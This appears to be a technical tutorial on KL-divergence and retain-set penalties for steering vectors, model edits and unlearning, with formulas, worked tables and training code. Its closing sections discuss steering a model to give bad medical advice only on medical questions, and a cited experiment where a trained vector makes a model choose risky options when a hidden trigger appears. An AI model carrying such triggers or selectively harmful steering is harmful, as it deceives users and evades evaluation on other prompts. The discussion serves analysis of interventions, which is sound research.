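# KL-divergence and retain-set penalties for steering vectors, model edits and unlearning

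## What a retain penalty is and what it protects

A retain penalty is a term in a training loss that grows as a modified language model behaves less like the original on inputs where its behavior should stay the same. Researchers use one when they want to change one thing about a trained model, such as its tone, a stored fact, or its memory of a private document. The rest of the loss measures only whether the model has changed in the intended way.

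A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Each token position has a vector of numbers, the hidden activations, which successive layers update. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update as a sum: the vector from the layer below, plus what attention brings in from earlier tokens, plus the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP. From the last layer's vector, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training uses a loss, a number that is low when the output is what engineers want, and an optimizer, which lowers the loss by adjusting parameters in many small steps. A common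 loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the wanted token.

### Three things to train

A steering vector is a vector added to the hidden activations while the model runs. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, write the operation as h ← h + αv, where h is the activation at one token and layer, v is the direction and α is the strength. Some methods compute v by subtracting average activations on contrasting prompts. The vectors discussed here are instead trained by gradient descent, which keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts v until the model's replies show the wanted concept. Because αv doesn't depend on the prompt's topic, the same shift applies to a question about tax law and a request for a poem. Bao and colleagues warn that vectors acting on every token, in both prompt and reply, can badly degrade a model even when α is carefully chosen.

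A rank-one edit adds the outer product of two vectors to one weight matrix, W → W + uwᵀ, usually to rewrite a single fact. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix of an MLP as a memory that maps a key vector, which represents a subject such as the Space Needle, to a value vector, which represents what the model recalls about that subject. Their method, ROME, finds the new value by gradient descent, using a loss with a small KL term, and then computes the weight change with a formula. On any other input, with key k, the edit shifts the matrix's output by u(w·k), which is zero if k is perpendicular to w and grows with their overlap.

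An unlearning update typically changes many weights to remove what a model learned from certain texts, called the forget set. The remaining training data are the retain set. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe the ideal result as a model that behaves like one retrained without the forget set, though such retraining is rarely feasible for a large model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. But many of the tokens in that set are unrelated to the unwanted knowledge, and the model gets worse at predicting those too. Most methods therefore add a loss term on the retain set. Steering and editing have no forget set, but the term "retain set" still applies to any collection of prompts or texts on which the model's behavior should stay the same.

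### Why a target-only loss does damage

Suppose a model completes "The Wexcombe Museum is in the city of" with "Leeds" at 88 percent probability and "York" at 12 percent, and no other completions are possible. The museum moves to York, so an editor wants to swap the two probabilities. The model also gives "Leeds" 88 percent for the Wexcombe Library, which has not moved, so that probability should stay the same.

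The editor can adjust two numbers, a and b, which both start at zero. On the museum prompt, they raise the logit of "York" by a + b. The library prompt shares only the first activation, so its "York" logit rises by only a. Swapping the percentages on the museum prompt requires a + b = 4. The target loss is the same for every pair that meets this condition, including pairs that also change the model's answer on the library prompt to "York".

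Both numbers have the same effect on the museum prompt, so gradient descent raises them together and arrives at a = b = 2. The model now gives even odds on where the library is.

With a real vocabulary, even at the edited prompt, a loss on "York" doesn't determine how the remaining 12 percent of the probability is divided among thousands of other tokens. *KLOD* (2026), a fact-editing method, adds a term that keeps the relative probabilities of the non-target tokens at their old values. The term leaves out the target token because a penalty on the whole distribution at that prompt would work against the edit.

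Changing a model's answer to one prompt can damage many of its answers to other prompts. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, fine-tuned all layers of a question-answering model until one chosen answer changed. The edits always succeeded, but the model kept its original answer on only about 68 percent of other questions.

### The general loss

A retain penalty breaks the tie between settings that meet the target equally well:

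$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{target}}(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} D\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x),\; p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here θ is whatever the optimizer adjusts, R is the retain set, p_ref is the next-token distribution of the unmodified model (the reference model), and p_θ is that of the changed model. D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much that distance counts. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, use this form with an unlearning loss as the first term, and sum the divergence over the token positions of retained text. For steering, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) maximizes a reward minus λ times the divergence from the unsteered model. It measures that divergence on the same prompt it steers, so the penalty also limits how far the vector moves the target behaviour.

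The usual D is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is also asymmetric, so swapping P and Q generally changes its value. The table shows it for the Wexcombe Library, using the reference model's distribution as P and natural logarithms. In all five settings, the probability that the museum is in York is 88 percent.

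| a, b | "York" for the library | KL on the library prompt | Size of change, √(a² + b²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 88% | 1.52 | 4.00 |
| 2, 2 | 50% | 0.33 | 2.83 |
| 1, 3 | 27% | 0.07 | 3.16 |
| 0, 4 | 12% | 0 | 4.00 |
| −2, 6 | 2% | 0.13 | 6.32 |

Any positive λ makes (0, 4) the best of the five settings. Protecting the library doesn't weaken the edit here, because this setting meets the target without affecting the library. When the two prompts share all their activations, no setting does both, and λ determines how much of the edit is lost.

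The idea comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) recorded an image classifier's outputs before training it on a new task, then penalized departures from those outputs. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) brought a separately weighted KL term into model editing.

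Writing such a loss requires choosing the divergence, the prompts, the token positions and the weight, and practice varies on all four. Wu and Zhou put the reference model first in the KL divergence, while *CALIBURN* (2026), also on unlearning, puts the changed model first, though both cite the same 2024 benchmark paper for the term. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) divides the retain set into general knowledge and neighbour data, which resemble the forget set but lack the unlearning target. Because a text has a next-token distribution at every position, the penalty can cover all positions or only some. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) takes the KL divergence only at the answer tokens for question answering, and at all tokens for retain text from Wikipedia.

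Sinitsin and colleagues measured a trade-off in setting the weight of the KL term. They trained an image classifier so that later edits to it would stay local. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the extra test error after an edit from 0.86 to 0.65 percentage points, but raised the classifier's error before any edit from 6.31 to 7.19 percent.

In model editing, what the penalty protects is called locality, the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model gives the same output as before. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) states the ideal as a constraint, identical output on every input outside the edit's scope, and notes that there are too many such inputs to test them all. A penalty on a sample of prompts is the workable substitute. Locality can miss a change that KL divergence measures. At (1, 3) in the table, the library's most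 likely city is still Leeds, so locality is perfect, but the probability of York has more than doubled, which a user who samples replies from the model would notice.

### Other ways to limit damage

One alternative is to bound the size of the parameter change and hope that a small change does little harm. The table shows how this can fail, since the smallest change that meets the target, (2, 2), leaves the library at even odds. De Cao and colleagues tested this on real models by training a hyper-network, a second network that predicts the weight update for a given fact, once with a KL constraint on other inputs and once with a bound on the update's Euclidean length. In question answering, the model kept 98.7 percent of its other answers under the KL constraint and 46.7 percent under the length bound. Fine-tuning all layers with a cap on how far any single weight could move preserved 95.6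 percent, but only 81 percent of edits succeeded, against 95 percent for the KL-trained editor. De Cao and colleagues explain that a network's outputs depend on its weights in a highly nonlinear way, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much the outputs will change. Their models were small by present standards, but this explanation should hold at any scale.

Weighting a bound on parameter changes can bring it closer to a KL penalty. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) penalizes changes more heavily for parameters that the model's predictions are more sensitive to, which approximates the KL divergence for small updates. Freezing whole layers is a cruder bound, and a KL term may then add little. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that removing the KL term from its neuron-level editor significantly reduced locality when all layers were open to editing,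 but hardly changed it when some were frozen.

Ordinary training on retained text, often called replay or rehearsal, looks closer to a retain penalty, and unlearning papers often group the two together. For instance, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, test Gradient Difference, which trains on retained text in this way, alongside KL minimization. Replay rewards the model for predicting the token that comes next in the text. If the text says the library is in Leeds, replay favours (−2, 6), where Leeds has a probability of 98 percent, over (0, 4), where the model is as sure as it was before. A KL penalty treats the extra confidence as drift. De Cao and colleagues argue for keeping the old scores as well as the old answers, because a deployed system may rely on probabilities that someone has tested and calibrated. A KL penalty also preserves the reference model's mistakes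 on the retain set, but it needs no correct answers, which helps when the original training data are unavailable. Where old data and labels are available, Li and Hoiem regard joint training on them as an upper bound on what their own method can achieve.

Projection is meant to make the damage impossible. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collects the key vectors for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component, and restricts the weight change to those directions. If the restriction were exact, the edited matrix would give its old output on every protected key, so the method drops the preservation term from the loss. In the Wexcombe case, protecting the library's direction forces a to zero and yields (0, 4) with no λ to tune. But if a second protected prompt uses only b, no direction is left for the edit, whereas a penalty would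 still allow a compromise between making the edit and preserving the protected outputs.

Real keys have a small component in nearly every direction, so Fang and colleagues need a threshold for which directions count as empty. After 2,000 sequential edits on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 67.9 for leaving neighbouring facts alone. The unedited model scored 89.5, and MEMIT, an earlier editor with a preservation term, scored 51.6. Later work disputes where the gain over MEMIT comes from. Yang and colleagues found that the default projection removes only a few dozen directions and that switching it off barely changed the results. Lowering the threshold protected other facts better but made the edits fail more often. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that the supposedly protected knowledge still shifts, increasingly over a long run of edits and often more than under MEMIT.

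In Yang and colleagues' tests, performance collapsed without AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of the update. De Cao and colleagues, however, got poor results when they bounded the update's length. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments fail in different ways. Thousands of successive edits can add up to a change large enough to wreck a model, which a size penalty limits directly, whereas a single edit can be small and still point in a harmful direction.

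## Write the divergence term

Because KL divergence is asymmetric, whoever writes the penalty has to decide which model goes first. Let P be the reference model's next-token distribution at one position and Q the changed model's. The two options are

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}$$

KL(P‖Q), or reference-to-edited KL, averages log(P/Q) under the reference model's probabilities. KL(Q‖P), or edited-to-reference KL, averages log(Q/P) under the changed model's probabilities. Many papers use "forward" and "reverse" instead, but the terms are not used consistently. *LEAF-OPD* (2026), a paper on forgetting by distillation (training a student model to match a teacher), uses "reverse KL" for KL(Q‖P). *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses it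 for KL(P‖Q).

### Deleted tokens and new tokens

The example below uses a vocabulary of three tokens. The edit has reduced token C's probability almost to zero and shared the difference between the other two. Contributions are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Token | Reference | Edited | Part of KL(P‖Q) | Part of KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.249 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
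| C | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.46 | −0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Reference-to-edited KL is nearly four times as large as edited-to-reference KL, and all of the excess comes from C. The log ratio for C is large in both formulas, but KL(P‖Q) multiplies it by 0.1 and KL(Q‖P) by 0.001. If the edit cut C's probability to one in a billion, reference-to-edited KL would rise to 1.75, while edited-to-reference KL would barely change, at 0.11.

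For a new token, the two figures swap. If the reference model gives C a probability of 0.001 and the edit raises it to 0.1, edited-to-reference KL is 0.37 and reference-to-edited KL is 0.10. The smaller figure reflects the probability that the new token takes from other tokens, and it hardly depends on how unlikely the new token was before the edit. Moving 10 percent of the probability to tokens the reference model almost never uses adds about 0.105 nats to KL(P‖Q), whether their old probability was one in a million or one in a trillion.

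Reference-to-edited KL mainly penalizes deleted tokens, and edited-to-reference KL mainly penalizes new ones. Which direction matters more depends on the intervention. Unlearning by gradient ascent lowers token probabilities, so its more likely side effect is deletion. A steering vector that leaks its concept into an answer about tax law adds words the reference model would hardly ever use there.

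### How hard each direction pulls

An optimizer responds to the gradient of the penalty, not to its value. Raising the logit z of token k slightly changes log Q(k) at a rate of 1 − Q(k), and the log probability of every other token at a rate of −Q(k). Substituting this into the two formulas gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}{\partial z_k}=Q(k)-P(k), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{\partial z_k}=Q(k)\left[\log\frac{Q(k)}{P(k)}-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\right]$$

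as *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) derives in full. For the nearly deleted token C, the gradients are −0.099 and −0.005. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so both penalties raise C's logit, but reference-to-edited KL does so about 20 times harder. As Q(C) falls towards zero, its gradient approaches −P(C), here −0.1, while the gradient of edited-to-reference KL vanishes. When C is the new token, the gradients are 0.10 and 0.42, and edited-to-reference KL pushes it down four times harder.

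Descent on the second formula, KL(Q‖P), lowers a token's logit only if the token's log ratio exceeds the divergence (*LEAF-OPD*). In the table, token A is already above its reference probability, but its log ratio of 0.07 is below the divergence of 0.10, so the penalty raises A's logit further. It first corrects B, which is further above its reference probability.

*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the vanishing gradient slows optimization but does not imply a different optimum. This is true of the penalty alone, since both versions have their only minimum at Q = P. But a retain penalty is always combined with a target loss, and training stops after a limited number of steps. If the target loss keeps lowering a token's probability, the penalty's near-zero gradient is too weak to restore it.

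The order of the KL can also change the optimum once the loss includes another term. Suppose that term is a reward r(v) for each token v. With edited-to-reference KL at weight λ, the best distribution is proportional to P(v)·exp(r(v)/λ). With the order reversed, Tang and Munos report that it is λP(v)/(c − r(v)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. As a token's reward falls, its probability therefore shrinks exponentially under the first penalty, but only in inverse proportion to c − r(v) under the second.

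### Which direction published methods use

*TOFU* (2024), the benchmark paper that Wu and Zhou cite for their retain term, puts the original model first. So do *KLOD*, in both of its preservation terms, and *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, which defines locality as a small KL from the original model to the edited one on unrelated inputs. Like *CALIBURN*, three more unlearning papers put the changed model first: *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) and *SEPS* (2025). These three present the term as a way to keep predictions close to the original model's, and either order would do that.

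*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) argues for its choice of KL direction because the two directions have different gradient dynamics when the model starts out almost certain of one token. But it applies KL only to the forget set, in models that fill in masked tokens, and its retain term is ordinary cross-entropy. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) avoids the choice by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded variant of KL.

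Experiments on related problems slightly favor putting the reference first. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a 546-million-parameter student trained on KL(P‖Q) from a larger teacher reached a cross-entropy of 2.42 on real text, compared with 2.70 for KL(Q‖P). In a toy model of forgetting, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that learning a new task to a fixed level reduced performance on the old one by 0.64 with KL(P‖Q) and 0.70 with KL(Q‖P). But P was the new task's distribution, so the experiment compared target losses, not retain penalties, and it used a training distribution with a single peak. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call KL(Q‖P) "mode-seeking" because it quickly concentrates probability on a few outputs, and KL(P‖Q) "mode-covering". Those labels describe a model that starts far from the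 distribution it should match, whereas a retain penalty starts at an exact match, and near that point the direction makes almost no difference.

### Why the penalty starts flat

If the intervention starts as no change, such as a steering vector of zeros, Q equals P and both gradients above are zero. The first optimizer step therefore depends only on the target loss. The penalty begins to counteract the target loss only after the intervention has changed the model's outputs.

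How fast it appears follows from a short calculation. Let the intervention add δ(v) to each token's logit. After the softmax,

$$\log Q(v)=\log P(v)+\delta(v)-\log \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\delta}\right]$$

where the last term keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Putting this into the definition gives KL(P‖Q) = log E_P[e^δ] − E_P[δ]. For small δ, the logarithm expands into the mean of δ plus half its variance plus smaller terms. The means cancel, leaving ½Var_P(δ). Only changes in the logits relative to one another count, since adding the same amount to all of them has no variance and leaves the probabilities alone.

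Now let u be the parameters being trained, and J the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to u. For small u, δ is approximately Ju, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\approx \tfrac12\,u^{\top}F\,u, \qquad F=J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(P)-PP^{\top}\big)J$$

F is the Fisher matrix, and averaging it over the retain set gives the matrix for the whole penalty. When u is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the penalty. KL(Q‖P) has the same leading term as KL(P‖Q), so the two are nearly equal for small u.

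F also shows which changes don't affect the divergence. On the Wexcombe Library prompt, only a moves the logit of "York", and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The entry of F for a is therefore 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.106 and all other entries are zero, so moving b doesn't change the divergence.

The quadratic approximation is accurate only for small changes from the starting distribution. The next table compares it with the exact divergence when only token C's logit is shifted, starting from the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

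| Shift in C's logit | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | ½uᵀFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.00043 | 0.00045 |
| −1 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| −4.6 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| +4.6 | 1.93 | 1.84 | 0.95 |

A shift of 4.6 changes the odds a hundredfold. At that size, the quadratic approximation overstates the divergence when C's probability falls close to zero and understates it when C becomes dominant.

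Unlike the KL penalty, cross-entropy on retained text has a nonzero gradient from the first step. If y is the next token in the text, the gradient for token k is Q(k) − 1 when k = y and Q(k) otherwise. With an unmodified model and C as the next token, the gradient is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), so the loss pushes the model strongly towards C before the intervention has done any harm.

If the reference model wrote the retained text, the cross-entropy gradient averaged over next tokens drawn from P is Q(k) − P(k), the same as the gradient of KL(P‖Q). *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) states more generally that KL(P‖Q) is the cross-entropy against P's full set of probabilities, minus the entropy of P, which training can't change. Ordinary training on the reference model's own samples is therefore a noisy version of the KL penalty.

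### Exact KL on fixed text

The simplest reliable method is to run both models on the same fixed passage of retained text, compute the KL over the whole vocabulary at each position, and average the results. *TOFU* averages over the positions in each text and then over texts, so a long text counts no more than a short one. For a steering vector, the reference model doesn't need a second copy of the weights, because running the model with the vector off gives P.

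Summing over the vocabulary takes memory. Sixteen texts of 512 tokens have 8,192 positions, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens each model produces about a billion probabilities, or 4.2 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Processing a few positions at a time reduces peak memory use. The direction of the divergence has a minor effect on the amount of computation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* counts twice as much work per token for KL(Q‖P) as for KL(P‖Q), because KL(Q‖P) also requires the entropy of the changing model.

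With fixed text, P never changes, so an engineer can compute it once and store it. Storing only the likeliest tokens saves a lot of space but can distort the penalty. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) shows that the gradient of KL(P‖Q) then becomes S·Q(k) − P(k), where S is the total of the stored probabilities and P(k) counts as zero for the dropped tokens. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the file drops C. The gradient at the unmodified model is then (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09) instead of zero. The penalty's minimum is at (0.78, 0.22, 0), so it pushes the model to delete token C, even though it was meant to prevent deletion. Treating all the dropped tokens as a single "other" outcome in both distributions restores the zero gradient at the unmodified model. Truncation is worse for edited-to-reference KL, which *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) notes is infinite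 wherever P is zero and Q is not.

Fixed text also fixes the contexts in which the penalty looks for drift. A changed model writing its own reply may wander into contexts that no retained passage contains, for instance after an odd first sentence. To cover these, the divergence has to compare whole replies. It still splits into a sum over tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)_{\text{reply}}=\sum_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

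Here y_{<t} is the part of the reply before token t, and the model named first must generate it. For reference-to-edited KL, that is the reference model, so a fixed set of replies is enough. For edited-to-reference KL, the edited model must generate new replies throughout training, because each update changes the replies it would produce.

### Sampled estimates and their gradients

Reinforcement learning code usually skips the sum over the vocabulary. It draws a token y from the changed model and records log Q(y) − log P(y), whose average is exactly KL(Q‖P). Using this number directly as a loss fails because automatic differentiation ignores how the parameters affect the chance of drawing y. It computes only the gradient of log Q(y), which always averages to zero under Q. In the first table, the estimate's derivative with respect to C's logit is 0.999 when the model draws C, once in a thousand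 draws, and −0.001 otherwise, so the average is zero. The penalty therefore adds noise to the gradient without restraining the model, although its logged value is correct on average.

Tang and Munos worked this out for three common estimates of KL(Q‖P).

| Estimate from a token y drawn from Q | Average value | Average gradient when differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| log(Q/P) | KL(Q‖P) | zero |
| log(Q/P) + P/Q − 1 | KL(Q‖P) | that of KL(P‖Q) |
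| ½[log(Q/P)]² | biased | that of KL(Q‖P) |

The middle estimate is popular because it varies less from sample to sample. It restrains the model, but with the divergence taken in the opposite direction from the one its users wrote down. The squared estimate gives the right gradient even though its value is wrong. Tang and Munos found such mistakes in widely used open-source libraries and in the published pseudocode of well-known methods.

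They also measured the consequences in a small problem with 100 possible outputs, starting the trained distribution away from the reference and minimizing the penalty alone. Differentiating log(Q/P) made the divergence grow, while the correct gradient reduced it. Anyone unsure of their code can run the same test on a slightly perturbed intervention. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics problems with little drift, the middle estimate and the correct gradient gave much the same trade-off between reward and KL, as expected from their shared quadratic term. When an 8-billion-parameter model started far from the 70-billion-parameter model it had to imitate, the middle estimate barely reduced KL(Q‖P).

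Summing per-token gradients over replies sampled from the model being trained introduces another error. Even if each gradient is correct, the sum ignores how each token affects the text that follows, and therefore later divergences. In the imitation experiment, including that effect lowered the divergence faster. Exact KL on fixed text avoids both problems because the parameters being trained don't influence which tokens appear.

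### A Fisher penalty for steering

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, from September 2026, replaces the KL of whole replies with the quadratic approximation. Its method, MISVO, adds a separate vector u_t to the last hidden activation at each position t of a reply, just before the matrix W that turns activations into logits. It trains new vectors for each prompt to raise a reward model's score for the reply.

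Because the vector enters right before W, the logits shift by exactly Wu_t, and W replaces J in the Fisher matrix. MISVO generates 16 or 32 replies with the vectors at zero, averages the Fisher matrix over them at each position, and then holds the average, F̄_t, fixed. The penalty is ½Σu_tᵀF̄_tu_t, and its gradient with respect to u_t is F̄_tu_t. To avoid building the matrix, the code computes s = Wu_t, then Wᵀ(P⊙s − P(Pᵀs)), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each product therefore takes about as much compute as one or two passes through W.

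The paper bounds the gap between F̄_tu_t and the true gradient of the reply-level KL(Q‖P). With V for the vocabulary size and B for the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, the gap is at most

$$3B^3\|u_t\|^2+\sqrt{V}\,B^3\|u_t\|\sum_{\tau<t}\|u_\tau\|+B^3\sum_{\tau>t}\|u_\tau\|^2$$

The first part of the error comes from evaluating the Fisher matrix at zero steering, the second from using the unsteered model's replies as context, and the third from ignoring the effect on later tokens. All three are quadratic in the size of the vectors, while the gradient is linear, so the relative error goes to zero as the vectors shrink. For large vectors the bound is weak, since √V alone is about 360 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

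In the main experiments, on four models with 1.2 to 14 billion parameters, MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven settings, though in one of the six it tied with sampling many replies and keeping the best. The reward is the best score among all replies generated during the search, so generating many replies can raise it even if the vector is useless. A separate comparison, on 100 prompts with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, measured drift as KL(Q‖P) over the full vocabulary, summed over replies of up to 512 tokens that the unsteered model wrote.

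| Penalty | Reward | Final KL | Final length of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher (MISVO) | 9.60 | 47.5 | 340 |
| None | 9.31 | 162.2 | 475 |
| Direct KL | 8.49 | 120.1 | 459 |
| Squared norm | 8.39 | 0.92 | 48 |

The Fisher penalty gave higher reward and less drift than either direct KL or no penalty. Keeping the best of 256 unsteered replies scored 8.89, more than the direct-KL or squared-norm version. Rewards varied by about 3 points from prompt to prompt, so each average has a standard error of roughly 0.3, and the Fisher penalty's lead in reward over no penalty is within the noise. Its reduction in KL is far too large to be noise.

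These results don't show that the approximation works better than direct KL, because each row tests a penalty at only one weight, and other weights would give different results. The squared-norm penalty held the vectors to a seventh of the length that MISVO's reached, so it may have been too strong. A lighter one might match MISVO or fall well short. The comparison also doesn't explain why direct KL did poorly. Noise in the sampled gradient is a plausible cause, but the authors leave the question open.

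In a second test, on 500 prompts, reward fell as the Fisher penalty came closer to KL, so the penalty's advantage is unlikely to come from approximating KL accurately. Re-estimating the matrix on text from the steered model, which brings the penalty closer to the true KL gradient, lowered the reward from 9.26 to 9.06. Updating the token probabilities as well lowered it to 8.92, and direct KL scored 8.35. Each version was run only once. MISVO took twice as long per prompt as sampling 256 replies and used nearly three times as much memory.

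MISVO's larger limitation as a retain penalty is that it penalizes drift only on the prompt it is steering, so its loss leaves out unrelated prompts. An engineer who wants one vector for all prompts could instead compute the Fisher matrix on a retain set. But if that vector acts at an earlier layer, J is no longer the fixed matrix W and depends on the prompt and every later layer. Exact KL on the retain set is then simpler to compute.

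## Train a steering vector with a retain penalty

A steering vector has only a few thousand parameters to train, and the code for training one with a retain penalty is short. The training data consists of target examples, which pair prompts with the replies the vector should elicit, and retain texts, which pair prompts with fixed replies.

### The training loop

1. Freeze the model's weights, pick a layer and set the vector v to zero.
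2. Run the unmodified model on the retain texts and store its next-token distribution at each position that predicts a reply token.
3. Run the model with the vector on a batch of target examples and compute the cross-entropy of the wanted replies.
4. Run the model with the vector on a batch of retain texts and compute the KL divergence from the stored distributions.
5. Multiply the KL by λ, add the two losses and update v alone. Then return to step 3 with new batches.

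In PyTorch-style code, where `run_with_vector` adds v to the activations at the chosen layer, the loop looks like this:

```python
v = torch.zeros(d_model, requires_grad=True)
optimizer = torch.optim.Adam([v], lr=learning_rate)

for target, retain in batches:
    logits = run_with_vector(target.tokens, v)
    target_loss = reply_cross_entropy(logits, target)

    log_q = run_with_vector(retain.tokens, v).log_softmax(-1)
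    log_p = retain.stored_log_probs
    kl = (log_p.exp() * (log_p - log_q)).sum(-1)
    retain_loss = kl[retain.reply_positions].mean()

    optimizer.zero_grad()
    (target_loss + lam * retain_loss).backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

For a thousand replies of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, storing the distributions takes about 26 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Storing the last hidden vector at each position instead takes about one gigabyte if each vector has 5,120 numbers, and multiplying it by the model's output matrix gives the same distribution. The layers below the steering vector compute the same activations on a fixed text whether steering is on or off, so an engineer can also store their output and skip them during training.

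A common mistake is to leave the vector off in step 4, which makes the KL zero throughout training, so the penalty has no effect. In a correct program, only the first KL value is zero. If that first value is well above zero, the two runs differ in something other than the vector, such as padding or numerical precision.

The penalty limits the KL only at the strength used in training, and the KL grows if someone raises the strength afterwards. Bao and colleagues train the strength α together with the direction v, so nobody has to search for a good strength for each new vector. They start from a random direction and set the initial α in proportion to the square root of the model's width, which keeps the entries of αv about the same size across model widths. With this starting point, a retain penalty would have a gradient from the first step, because a random vector of that size already changes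 the model's predictions on the retain texts.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) uses a similar loop to train directions linked to refusal. For the retain term, the unmodified model writes a 29-token reply to each harmless instruction. The term is the reference-to-edited KL, averaged over the reply's tokens and the last token of the chat template, where the model predicts the reply's first token. The retain weight is 1, and training converged before one full pass through 1,184 harmless instructions. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising the weight to 4 reduced the average loss on four general benchmarks and barely weakened the intended effect. Above 4, the intended effect dropped sharply.

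### One vector for every prompt

The vector is the same on every prompt, so any difference in its effect has to come from the rest of the model. As in the Fisher calculation, a small v changes the logits on prompt x by about J(x)v. J varies between prompts because the later layers are nonlinear and attention depends on the context, and only this variation lets a vector affect some prompts and spare others. A penalty can therefore move v towards directions with a large effect on the target prompts and a small one on the retain prompts, if such directions exist. It can't limit the effect to medical questions, for example, unless the model already responds to v differently on those questions.

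Suppose a model gives bad advice 12 percent of the time on any subject, and an experimenter wants to raise that to 88 percent on medical questions only. This requires raising the log-odds of bad advice on medical questions by about 4. The steering vector moves a units along one direction and b units along a second, perpendicular direction. Each unit along the first raises the log-odds by 3 on every question. Each unit along the second raises them by 1 on medical questions and by 0.1 on others.

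| Training | a | b | Bad advice, medical | Bad advice, other | Length of vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.2 | 0.4 | 88% | 84% | 1.3 |
| Strong penalty | −0.15 | 4.44 | 88% | 12% | 4.4 |

Without a penalty, gradient descent moves three times as far along the first direction as along the second, because the first has three times the effect on the target. With the penalty, gradient descent finds a vector that doesn't affect other questions, but this vector is 3.5 times as long as the one found without it. At that length, the linear approximation may fail in a real model.

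A constant vector can be more selective than this suggests. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. A trained vector added to the last token of every prompt produced this behavior with nearly 100 percent accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The vector probably works by changing what the last token attends to, so that the trigger, when present, passes on information that favors risk. When the researchers restored the last token's original attention queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working. Medical questions contain many words that could act as triggers, so a vector that works only on medical questions is at least possible.

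Low-rank adapters can be selective more directly. An adapter leaves a weight matrix frozen and trains a second matrix of low rank to add to it. With rank one, the added matrix has the same form as a rank-one edit, baᵀ, so it adds the vector b multiplied by a·z, where z is the layer's input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), on image generators, calls this a steering vector with an input-dependent weight, and *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes rank-one adapters in language models in the same way. If a·z is near zero on non-medical prompts, the adapter has little effect on them. Training doesn't necessarily produce such selectivity, however. Wang, Engels and colleagues compared the vectors that a rank-64 adapter added at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found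 that they nearly always lay along a single line.

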